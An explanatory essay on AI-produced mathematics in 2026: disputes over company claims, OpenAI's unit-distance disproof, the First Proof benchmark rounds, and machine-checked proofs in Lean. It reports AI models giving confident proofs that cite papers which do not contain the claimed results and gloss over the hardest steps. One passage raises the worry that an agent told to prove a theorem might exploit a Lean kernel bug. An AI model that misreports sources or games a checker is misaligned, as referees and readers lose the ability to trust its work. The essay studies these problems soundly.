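Two days after the announcement, Nguyễn (2026), in *AxiomProver solves an open problem*, asked other Lean users whether the result was really a big deal. Thomas Browning thought it "slightly overhyped". The conjecture came from a recent paper with six citations, five of them from Fel and one from Axiom. Timothy Chow added that perhaps nobody except Fel had tried to prove it, so no one could tell whether it was hard.

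Several participants also objected to the phrase "theory-building math", which they took to mean that Axiom ranked the result above Erdős problems. Adam Topaz at first found the proof very far from theory-building, but then realised he had been reading the files for another Axiom paper. He found the correct proof less elementary and "pretty impressive to have been done by AI". Kevin Buzzard said that a machine had answered a question whose answer no human had known, and that this was interesting however easy the question was. He suggested that anyone who thought the conjecture easy should try to prove it without looking at the proof.

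In May, François Charton, an engineer at the company, sided with the critics over the phrase. "Theory building is completely out of reach right now," he told Physics World.

By then Axiom had done more than most of its competitors to meet the working group's demand for peer-reviewed publication. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), five journals had accepted papers in which human authors explained proofs that AxiomProver had produced. The company gave Axios the story as an exclusive, so the journals' decisions also became publicity.

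Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, considers start-ups' results mostly correct and mostly not very interesting. One would expect correct results from companies that check their proofs in Lean, and Browning's findings about Fel's conjecture fit Litt's view that the results are mostly not very interesting. His judgement is harder to apply to the work Axiom published in the autumn.

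In October 2026, Axiom Math proved a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis for every Dedekind zeta function (each of the number systems called number fields has one). The company's *Selected publications* reports that the Fields Medallist Manjul Bhargava used the theorem the next day to make major progress on Artin's conjecture, a famous question about primes. That month, the company's engineers were formalizing a published proof about finite simple groups when they found counterexamples to a claim the proof relied on, and its mathematicians wrote a replacement.

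The autumn results also show why it matters how a company divides credit between its mathematicians and its AI system. Axiom credits its mathematicians with most of these results and AxiomProver with formalizing them. AxiomProver therefore seems to have contributed less to the discoveries than it did with Fel's conjecture, although the new results are more important mathematically.

### Are journals the remedy?

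The working group's remedy is publication in peer-reviewed venues. Gowers doubts this remedy in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* (July 2026). He thinks overstated claims are less serious than some of the other threats because there is "no shortage of people publicly (and rightly) pointing that out". He also dislikes the present journal system and would count its collapse under a flood of AI papers as a benefit.

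The speed of the corrections supports Gowers. Bloom answered Weil almost at once, and Browning had looked up the citations to Fel's paper within two days of Axiom's announcement. However, the corrections did not reach the same people as the claims. Browning was writing in a discussion forum for Lean users. Two days later, Harvey (2026), in *Axiom.AI Just Solved a Math Problem No Human Could Crack*, told eWeek's readers that AxiomProver had gone from solving known problems faster to discovering "something genuinely new". The article did not mention that perhaps only one human had tried to solve the problem. The working group is worried about public as well as expert opinion, but Gowers's reply deals mainly with the experts.

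Corrections also depend on what information critics have. Bloom could correct a claim because he knew what "open" meant on his own website, and Topaz could change his mind about Fel's conjecture because Axiom had published its files. In 2024, nobody outside Google DeepMind had comparable information about AlphaProof's method.

Peer review would have done little about this. A rule about where mathematicians publish would not have stopped Weil from posting on social media, and a full account of AlphaProof took more than fifteen months to produce. Five journals accepted Axiom's papers, but that doesn't show whether the company's publicity was accurate. Experts could evaluate a result quickly when its authors released the proof with the announcement, as Price and Axiom did.

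A better remedy would therefore be to ask whoever announces a result to disclose, at the same time, the proof, the system's input, the number of problems it attempted and the extent of the literature search. The working group asks for a disclosure section in papers, but this does not cover results that a company announces only by press release.

Gowers's dislike of journals is a separate matter that long predates AI. He argues that mathematicians now get almost all their mathematics from arXiv and that journals add only a little prestige. Yet he doesn't want a "free-for-all", because he fears that mathematical traditions could die if nobody organises the results. He expects the solution to be more innovative than the journal system but doesn't describe it.

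Bloom's website is the most obvious model, but most of mathematics lacks its advantages. Its problems are short, a single expert maintains the list, and many people enjoy working on them. Fel's conjecture was examined publicly because a company had advertised it. An ordinary paper on an unfashionable subject may have no careful reader apart from the referee, which is the best argument for keeping peer review in some form. The growing number of AI-generated proofs makes careful readers scarcer for both journals and websites.

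Gowers also doubts that "proper evaluation" could ever settle whether a result matters, because two mathematicians can disagree about its significance without either being clearly wrong. Browning and Buzzard had access to the same proof of Fel's conjecture and knew the same history, but they still disagreed about how important the result was, and a referee would have added one more opinion.

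## OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, May 2026

On 20 May 2026, thirteen days before the declaration came out, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Ochigame said in the declaration's press release, which Harris posted on Silicon Reckoner, that the result raised worries about closed access, inadequate attribution of related ideas, and a lack of transparency about methods and resources. These worries are more specific than most of the declaration, and OpenAI published enough about the result for outsiders to check whether the worries are justified.

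### Counting unit distances

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. The corners and centre of a regular hexagon with sides of length 1 give seven points and twelve such pairs, six along the sides and six between the centre and the corners. Seven points spaced one unit apart along a line give only six. For large n nobody can find the best arrangement by trial, so mathematicians study how fast the maximum number of pairs grows as n increases.

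Erdős used a square grid. If neighbouring points are one unit apart, each point away from the edge has four partners at distance 1. If they are 1/5 apart, it has twelve, because 3² + 4² = 5² makes some diagonals exactly one unit long too. A spacing of 1/√65 gives sixteen. A finer grid isn't always better, because more of the partners fall outside it. In a 16 by 16 grid, a spacing of 1/5 produces 976 unit distances and 1/√65 only 912, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. By choosing the spacing well, Erdős got at least n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some positive constant c. Since c/log log n tends to zero, this grows only slightly faster than n.

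He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the maximum is at most n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) tends to zero as n grows. He could prove only a much weaker bound, a constant times n^(3/2). It holds because two circles of radius 1 cross at most twice, so for any two points, at most two other points are at distance 1 from both. Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered the exponent to 4/3 in 1984, and nobody has improved on it since, according to the record page *Erdős unit distance exponent*.

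In 1982, Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof, and later $500. Most experts expected a proof, partly because the conjecture holds for almost every other way of measuring distance in the plane.

The model proved the opposite. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) state the model's theorem that, for some ε > 0, there is a sequence of point sets P, with sizes tending to infinity, that each have at least |P|^(1 + ε) unit distances, where |P| is the number of points in P. As the sets grow, ε stays fixed, whereas Erdős's extra term shrinks to zero.

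The model's proof gave no value for ε. The simplified proof by Alon and colleagues gives about 6.24 × 10^−38, and Will Sawin of Princeton soon raised this to 0.014114 (quoted in Senger, 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*). Others have since tried to improve it, for example in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026). The true exponent could still lie anywhere from 1.014114 to 4/3.

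These results give no improvement for sets small enough to draw. Even for n = 10^21 points, n^0.014114 is only about 2. Understanding AI shows a set of 1,345 points, built in a similar way, that has 5,916 unit distances, while a 36 by 36 grid has 7,632 with only 1,296 points.

### A grid in many dimensions

The proof starts from Erdős's grid, whose points can be written as complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Adding a complex number of absolute value 1 moves a point by exactly one unit, so the aim is to find a set with many such moves between its points. These moves come from factoring primes. For example, 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is a diagonal move of length 1 in the grid with spacing 1/5. The prime 13 factors in the same way, and each further prime of this kind roughly doubles the number of moves.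 But each one also increases the denominators, so the grid has to be finer and needs more points, which almost cancels the gain in Erdős's construction.

The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. A number field extends the ordinary fractions with roots of polynomials, and its degree measures the size of the extension. In the fields the model chose, each of t primes splits into f pairs of factors instead of one pair, and f grows with the degree. Picking one factor from each pair gives 2^(tf) combinations, with the same denominators as before.

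Not every combination corresponds to a number. The factors are ideals, which stand in for numbers in fields where unique factorization fails. Ideals fall into a finite number h of classes, so at least 2^(tf)/h of the combinations share a class. Dividing any of these by a fixed one gives an ideal that corresponds to a number, and dividing that number by its complex conjugate gives a move of length 1.

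This works only if h doesn't grow too fast. The proof requires infinitely many larger and larger fields in which h is at most H^f, for some constant H smaller than 2^t. The model found them in infinite class field towers, which are sequences of fields, each containing the last, whose degree grows while their root discriminant, a measure of complexity, stays the same. Golod and Shafarevich proved in 1964 that such towers exist. The model built the bottom field from ℓ auxiliary primes and showed that it could make about ℓ² other primes split all the way up the tower, while log H grows only like ℓ log ℓ. H is therefore smaller than 2^t when ℓ is large enough.

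The last step produces a set of points in the plane. A number in one of these fields has f complex coordinates, and each of the moves has absolute value 1 in all of them. The model took the points of the resulting high-dimensional grid that lie in a bounded region and kept only their first coordinates. The points remain distinct, and every move still has length 1. The region holds at most e^(Bf) points, and a point has on average at least e^(γf/2) partners at distance 1, where B and γ are positive constants. For n points, the average number of partners is therefore at least n^(γ/(2B)), a fixed power of n.

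Most of these ingredients are older. In 2007, Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, who later co-organised the Leiden workshop, used a similar argument about factors in the same class. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had shown how to make chosen primes split throughout a tower, and coding theorists had been using grids from such towers since the 1980s. The new idea was to let the degree grow without limit in a problem about the plane. Sawin explains that this was hard to see because replacing Erdős's number system with any other single field of a suitable kind only gives his bound again, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters.

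### How OpenAI obtained and checked the proof

OpenAI (2026) attributes the proof to an internal, general-purpose reasoning model that the company had not trained specifically for mathematics. Researchers ran it on "a collection of Erdős problems" to test whether it could contribute to research. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* adds that an AI system wrote the prompt, which required either a proof or a disproof and ruled out partial progress. OpenAI's researchers examined the answer closely only after an automated grader had rated it with high confidence.

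Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the argument because he knew about class field towers. Litt writes that he soon convinced himself it was correct. The company also approached Sawin, Gowers, Bloom and others, nine of whom wrote the companion paper by Alon and colleagues. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, they wrote it without OpenAI's direct involvement.

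OpenAI chose its own checkers, but this matters less because the proof is not hard to check. Victor Wang, one of the nine, notes that the simplified version takes only a few pages and that people might have been less willing to go through a longer one. The choice of Bloom was also reassuring, since he had publicly rebuked the company in October over its false claim about ten Erdős problems.

Software has since confirmed most of the argument. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a formalization in 14,831 lines of Lean, and the Aleph Prover system produced a separate one of about 33,000 lines. Both assume two theorems from the 1960s, one by Golod and Shafarevich and one by Shafarevich alone.

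### What the checkers thought of it

Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. Jacob Tsimerman said he would have accepted it for any journal. Litt called it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

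They were more reserved about the result's implications. When Gowers first heard of it, he thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were finished, and was relieved the next morning to learn that it was a disproof. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, but he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things until one happened to work.

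To make this more precise, Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, the list might begin with looking for a counterexample, then generalising Erdős's grid, then trying fields of increasing degree. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated solution of a related Erdős problem on the number of distinct distances would need a considerably longer list. There is some evidence for his view. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a postdoc at the University of Michigan, found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture when given a small hint.

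Melanie Matchett Wood goes further and believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had met a month earlier to look for one and had spent as long on it as they did on the model's proof. She adds that nobody would have had a reason to assemble them. Tsimerman's experience is slight evidence against her view. He had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree, and had thought of letting the degree increase but considered it "a very scary dynamic". He warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is complete.

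Bloom asks whether the proof taught mathematicians anything about the problem, and answers "a moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory is more useful in this part of geometry than people had suspected, but it introduced none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

In the weeks after the announcement, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues used similar techniques to settle the sum-product conjecture, another Erdős problem, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*. Sawin also tried to extend the method to distinct distances and to unit distances in three dimensions, but found serious obstacles in both cases.

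Gowers didn't expect his relief to last. He bet that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians would struggle to dismiss as easier than they had looked.

### Closed access

Ochigame's first charge is factually correct. The model was internal, so nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the run or try the model on their own problems.

Anyone with the right background can read the proof, and Lean users can check most of it by machine. In this respect, the result satisfies the declaration's principle that nobody should need proprietary equipment to understand an argument. The objection about access is stronger for competition between researchers, because in May 2026 a few people at one company had a tool that could settle a famous problem, and other mathematicians could not buy or borrow it.

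Ma's experiment with GPT-5.5 only partly closes that gap, because Ma already knew that the conjecture was false and what sort of counterexample to look for. According to Gowers, working these things out was a large part of the difficulty.

### Attribution of related ideas

The model's final answer, which takes up about three pages of OpenAI's paper, mentions several mathematicians by name, in phrases such as "the Golod-Shafarevich argument", but cites no papers. OpenAI's researchers added the references afterwards. They cite Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna and state that the construction of the fields is a special case of Hajir and Maire's method. They don't cite Ellenberg and Venkatesh.

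In the companion paper, Wood objected to the missing history. She was sharper in Scientific American, saying that a human who knew of such closely related results and failed to credit them would be guilty of "professional malpractice". Colleagues usually assume that a human author who omits a source didn't know about it, but this is much harder to assume of a model trained on a large part of the literature.

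It is less clear how much the proof owes to Ellenberg and Venkatesh. Alon and colleagues describe it as relying crucially on ideas that "at least in retrospect" belong to Ellenberg, Venkatesh and others. But they also point out that the earlier argument needed only one number with the right properties, while this one needs a great many, and that many of the details differ. The model may have adapted the idea from Ellenberg and Venkatesh's paper, absorbed it from later work or found it independently. Its full reasoning might help settle this, but OpenAI released only an abridged version. Wang thinks this version probably shows the model using the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna.

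The charge of inadequate attribution is therefore justified for the model's answer and partly justified for OpenAI's paper. It is not justified for the announcement as a whole, because OpenAI linked on the same day to the companion paper, which carefully describes the earlier work. In effect, the nine mathematicians did the search for sources that authors should do under the declaration. They knew the relevant number theory deeply and had a famous result to work on, and most AI-generated proofs will not attract as many expert readers.

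Wang also asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna ever imagined that an AI might use their papers to produce headlines with "significant ensuing financial implications". This question concerns consent, so better citations would not answer it.

### Methods and resources

Ochigame put the third charge most strongly to the New York Times. In a remark that Smithsonian magazine quotes, Ochigame said that OpenAI had "disclosed nothing about the methods, human-written prompts, training data or computational resources consumed". "Nothing" is too strong for what the company has published:

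| | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An internal, general-purpose reasoning model | Its name and training data |
| Prompt | The full text, written by an AI system | The instructions given to that system |
| Output | The final answer word for word, and an abridged version of the reasoning | The full reasoning |
| Attempts | A chart of success rates on this problem | The number of other problems tried, and the results |
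| Resources | The relative effect of more computing on success | The cost of the proof |

Scientific American and Smithsonian magazine reported that OpenAI had withheld the model's original output. The company's paper does contain the original final answer. But the paper is undated, and OpenAI may have added the prompt and answer after the reporters and Ochigame had looked.

The chart is more informative than what companies usually provide. Even with the largest budget, the model solved the problem only about half the time, so it could repeat the result, but not reliably. However, OpenAI ran this test after verifying the proof, and only on this problem, which it already knew the model could solve.

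More seriously, OpenAI did not say how many other Erdős problems were in the collection. Google DeepMind's researchers published such a count in January, including failures, so a company can disclose this without obvious harm. Bloom, who had helped OpenAI explain its proof, later made the same complaint about announced solutions in general, calling them "a numerator without a denominator" in a study he wrote with Adamczewski for Epoch AI. Tao lists attempts, human help and computing among the facts that companies often omit.

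In *On LLM Math Capabilities*, Rybin (2026) made a rough outside estimate that the disproof cost between $100 and $540 to generate. The abridged reasoning is about 120 pages long, and Rybin assumed that the original was twenty times as long, or at most two million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). The factor of twenty is a guess, and the estimate covers a single successful run, excluding unsuccessful runs, the other problems and the training of the model. If the estimate is even roughly right, cost did not keep other mathematicians from doing the same, and OpenAI had little reason to keep the figure private.

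Portegies blames commercial interest for this kind of secrecy, and told Scientific American that with AI proofs "we retreat behind closed doors". Readers need the missing facts to judge what the model can do, which was the main subject of OpenAI's announcement, but not to decide whether the theorem is true. Wood argues in the companion paper that one success does not show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. She also thinks mathematicians are not prepared for how convincing the wrong proofs can be.

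## Can AI-generated proofs be trusted? First Proof and machine-checked proofs

Wood's two doubts are about how often AI systems wrongly claim a proof and how convincing the wrong proofs are. Both are close to the declaration's first threat, which covers formalizations as well as prose. Since February 2026, mathematicians in a project called First Proof have been measuring how often AI proofs are right. Two enormous formal proofs from the autumn, of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, show how far software can take over the checking.

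### Ten unpublished questions

In February, eleven researchers, including the Fields Medallist Martin Hairer, posted ten questions from their own research online. They had solved all ten but published none of the solutions, so the solutions could not have been in a language model's training data. They posted the answers in encrypted form (*First Proof*, 2026) and gave AI companies and the public a week to attempt the questions.

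The language models together solved at least six of the ten problems, according to Harvard's account of the project. Nobody formally graded the answers. The organisers found some answers nearly impossible to check and often couldn't tell how much people had helped. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems, people had chosen the best of a few attempts to submit.

The organisers therefore ran the second round themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) contains every solution, referee report and log. Contributors supplied ten new problems with proofs of at most eight pages, and agreed not to work for AI companies during the project. They first tried their problems on several language models, under an arrangement that stopped the providers from keeping the data. The organisers dropped two candidates because their answers followed quickly from existing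 papers. None of the models solved the remaining ten.

Four systems then had 24 hours to solve all ten problems without human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt for each problem. The others were "harnesses", programs that academic teams had written to call publicly available language models many times. Liam Price, the amateur behind the proof of Erdős problem 1196, belonged to the ProofCouncil team, and Terence Tao was a senior member of the UCLA team.

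Thirty experts graded the results in June. Two or three of them read each solution, which was labelled only with an animal name such as Ocelot or Badger. A solution with a mathematical error could still pass with "minor revisions" if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without a further check. Poor writing and missing citations were not enough to fail a correct proof.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
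|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil lost one problem to a fault in OpenAI's service, and technical faults corrupted part of Momus's run, so both scores may be a little too low.

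### What the errors looked like

At least five of the 22 failures were unlikely to mislead anyone because they included an admission that the proof was incomplete. Many of the others were much closer to what the working group describes. Referees repeatedly found solutions that covered the routine parts in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest step, with an appeal to "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that did not contain the result.

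Problem 3 is a good example because it is easy to state. Suppose we give several coins weights that add up to 1, then toss them, and each lands heads with probability p. The total weight of the heads is p on average. The problem is to find the values of p for which this total has probability at least p of being at least p, whatever the weights.

The solutions by ChatGPT and the UCLA harness each depended on two lemmas attributed to published papers that didn't contain them. Referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA lemmas, and pointed out that a slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's would have settled a form of an open conjecture. ProofCouncil passed with a narrower result. It proved the inequality when p is 1/k for a whole number k, and when p is 2/k for k of at least 6, which seems to be new.

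ChatGPT's solution to problem 4 deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem almost identical to the problem. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who wrote the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem.

The error in its solution to problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, was subtler. The argument used a result that holds for almost every starting point as if it held for every one, which hid the main difficulty. Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the error. ProofCouncil solved the same problem correctly, with an approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. The human authors had taken four to five weeks to solve it.

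These results largely confirm the working group's June description of AI proofs. The same base model could produce a good proof and a bad one in the same confident style, and only a specialist could tell them apart.

### The October round

Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* graded the June results C–. Those results were out of date by October, when ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven (First Proof, 2026). Every problem had at least one correct solution. The proofs could be longer than in June, up to twelve pages, but the costs had fallen to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra.

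The organisers had also introduced negative marks, so that a wrong answer scored less than no answer. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five problems and got three of the other five right, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Every solution from Humanize, which ran on a model with freely downloadable weights, contained major errors.

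*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against combining the June and October results into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. The improvement is still too large to dismiss. But three of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers were not correct, and a referee who receives one of the ten doesn't know in advance whether it is correct. The open-weight result also complicates the declaration's advice to consider non-proprietary tools even when this causes a delay, since here the drawback was much less reliable proofs.

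### The load on reviewers

First Proof gives some idea of how much expert time it takes to check the AI-written papers that journal editors complained about in Leiden. Thirty experts met for two days in June to grade 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of work per solution. ChatGPT's solutions had cost about $12 each to produce, and by October GPT-6 Astra's cost less than $4.

Proofs that are nearly right can take the longest to assess. One step in ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 relied on a supposedly known fact, but neither of the cited papers proved it in general. The referees thought it was probably true and spent a lot of time trying to prove it. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair ProofCouncil's argument for problem 10.

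Journals had little spare capacity to check proofs even before AI. Fukui cites the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson's view that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Fukui also cites interviews in which editors of leading journals said they judge a paper's importance before checking its correctness. This spares referees from checking dull AI papers, but it helps less with claims to have solved famous problems, because those problems are obviously important.

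Fukui submitted such a claim himself in 2026. He thought he had proved that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer for a number theory journal declined to look for the error, saying that proofs of this kind almost always contain one and that few number theorists would agree to search for it. The reviewer suggested that Fukui formalize the proof in Lean, with AI's help, before submitting it anywhere.

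Fukui had never written Lean, but he spent the next few months doing this and found the gap. His argument required certain expressions never to be square numbers, and he had shown only that they were not squares as polynomials, which is a weaker property. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number. The step did not pass Lean's check until he stated the missing claim as a separate hypothesis, and he then saw that his sixty pages did not prove it.

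The working group similarly suggests that organisations seek formal verification or outside review before submission. In Fukui's case, checking before submission meant that the author who wanted the result did months of work that would otherwise have fallen to referees.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

First Proof's referees complained most about skipped steps, which an author cannot hide in Lean. Lean expands the author's text into a fully explicit proof, which its kernel checks. Anything left unproved must appear as a placeholder, a hypothesis or an extra axiom. A command lists the axioms behind a theorem, and mathematicians expect at most Lean's three standard ones.

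A valid proof can still be of the wrong statement, as nearly happened with the zeta function at s = 1. Kevin Buzzard gives a simpler example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. A beginner might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

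That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, and subtraction can cause one. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another always gives a natural number, so 2 − 3 is 0.

Suppose someone moves all the terms of Fermat's equation to one side and asks for positive natural numbers with a³ + b³ − c³ = 0. In ordinary arithmetic there are none. In Lean, a = 1, b = 1 and c = 2 is a solution, because Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 for 1 + 1 − 8. The kernel would rightly accept this proof, and a careless reader might conclude that a computer had refuted Fermat's Last Theorem. Stating the problem with integers avoids this, because Lean then gives −6.

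An expert would spot either mistake at once in a one-line statement, but some statements are far longer. In the autumn, Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. To know what Axiom's system proved, a reader has to check about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the system's success in proving the statement was the best evidence that the statement was right.

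Sometimes the formal proof is of something other than the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an internal model, and fewer than half came with Lean code. Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code proved more, but a reader who sees a paper next to a Lean file could easily assume that the file proves the main theorem.

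Days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. According to Buzzard, the three withdrawn proofs had no Lean code, and the cause was a sign error. A tired referee may miss this kind of error, which a proof assistant's kernel would catch.

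### Bugs in the checker

All this assumes that the kernel works, which was not always true in the summer of 2026. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, uses a bug in Lean to make a tiny false proof of the theorem appear as checked. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, which affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

AI made these bugs more worrying because it had become very good at finding them, and because people began to wonder whether an AI agent told to prove a theorem might exploit one instead of finding a valid proof. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

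Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers, since two programs written independently are unlikely to contain the same bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that come with Lean. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. This is slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked that proof. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler, which could have bugs, so Breitner had AI translate it into the programming language Rust.

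### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Since 2024, Buzzard has led a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem by hand, on a five-year grant. On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had formalized the theorem in eleven days, largely on its own, in 13 million lines of Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the run lasted from 7 to 17 August and that the proof used only the three standard axioms and no placeholders.

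Dozens of Claude agents worked in parallel. Early attempts had failed because agents lost track of what they were doing and repeated one another's work. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, credits the eventual success to the platform Prove2Me, which keeps all the statements in one tree and records which depend on which. An agent could then prove one statement from others in the tree and leave the rest to other agents.

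Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the result. He put the code in a sandbox in case it contained something harmful, and his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, so it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on that.

Buzzard called the work an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" that proved the theorem from only the axioms of mathematics, and said that such AI-written code was now robust enough for others to build on. But he also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Claude had formalized a 1995 exposition of the original proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor, which mathematicians had accepted for three decades. Buzzard's own project follows a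 more modern proof, as he explained in Xena's *FLT*, so Claude did not make all of it redundant.

The theorem was never in doubt, so the formalization mainly tested the method, which worked on a proof that draws on several large areas of mathematics. Its success also undermines the view that formal checking is too laborious for difficult research. The public reaction was muted, and a week later Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, remarked that the news had "hardly caused a stir".

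### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November was a harder test, because there was no accepted proof to compare it with. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line in the complex plane. Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day of the release:

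1. *Is the formal statement right?* It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. *Does the code prove that statement?* Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
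4. *Is the proof valid?* Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did con-leche, its Rust translation and several checkers by other people.

The first answer matters most, because Loeffler and Stoll had described the formal statement a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have chosen a convenient one. Fukui calls the people who wrote and checked that statement the effective referees of the proof.

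Andrew Sutherland, who edits a number theory journal, also connected the theorem to statements that don't mention the zeta function. One, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, is that for every positive whole number n, the sum of n's divisors is at most H + e^H log H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.3. This inequality is true for every n exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true, so someone who distrusts Lean's definition of the zeta function can read the inequality instead.

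*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a further check, run at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and a second kernel checked nearly 1.5 million declarations and found no errors. Rubinstein used an AI tool to run the check, but he published the scripts so anyone can repeat it.

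The working group's worry about unreliable formalizations does not apply to this proof, partly because the problem was so famous that experts had agreed on a formal statement in advance and dozens of people volunteered their computers. The 5,600 lines behind Axiom's theorem have had no comparable scrutiny, and most theorems will get less attention than that one.

### Correct but not yet understood

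Commenting on the declaration in July, Gowers thought the threat from unreliable proofs had already weakened. The later evidence mostly supports him. Between June and October, the best score in First Proof rose from six to nine, and formal proofs of 13 and 17 million lines passed every check experts could think of. By September, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem also had a computer-checked proof. The threat remains for papers without formal proofs and formal proofs whose statements nobody has read.

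One reply to Gowers is that a proof should also show why its conclusion is true, as the declaration says in its first value. The mathematician William Thurston, whom Fukui cites, argued in 1994 that the real product of mathematics is understanding, and that formal checking is not the main reason its results are reliable. In the extreme case of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians were certain of the result within a day, but not even Alpöge could fully explain the proof. He wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument, and that it would be wrong to post an enormous unreadable document.

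Tao's rule that authors should not publish a result they cannot explain in a clear talk to experts would have required Alpöge to wait. Mathematicians would probably have gained little from the delay. The release let many people start work on an explanation immediately, knowing that the theorem was true. Five days later, a rewritten formal proof had 112,827 lines, down from 17 million. Rubinstein posted a 265-page guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, though it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

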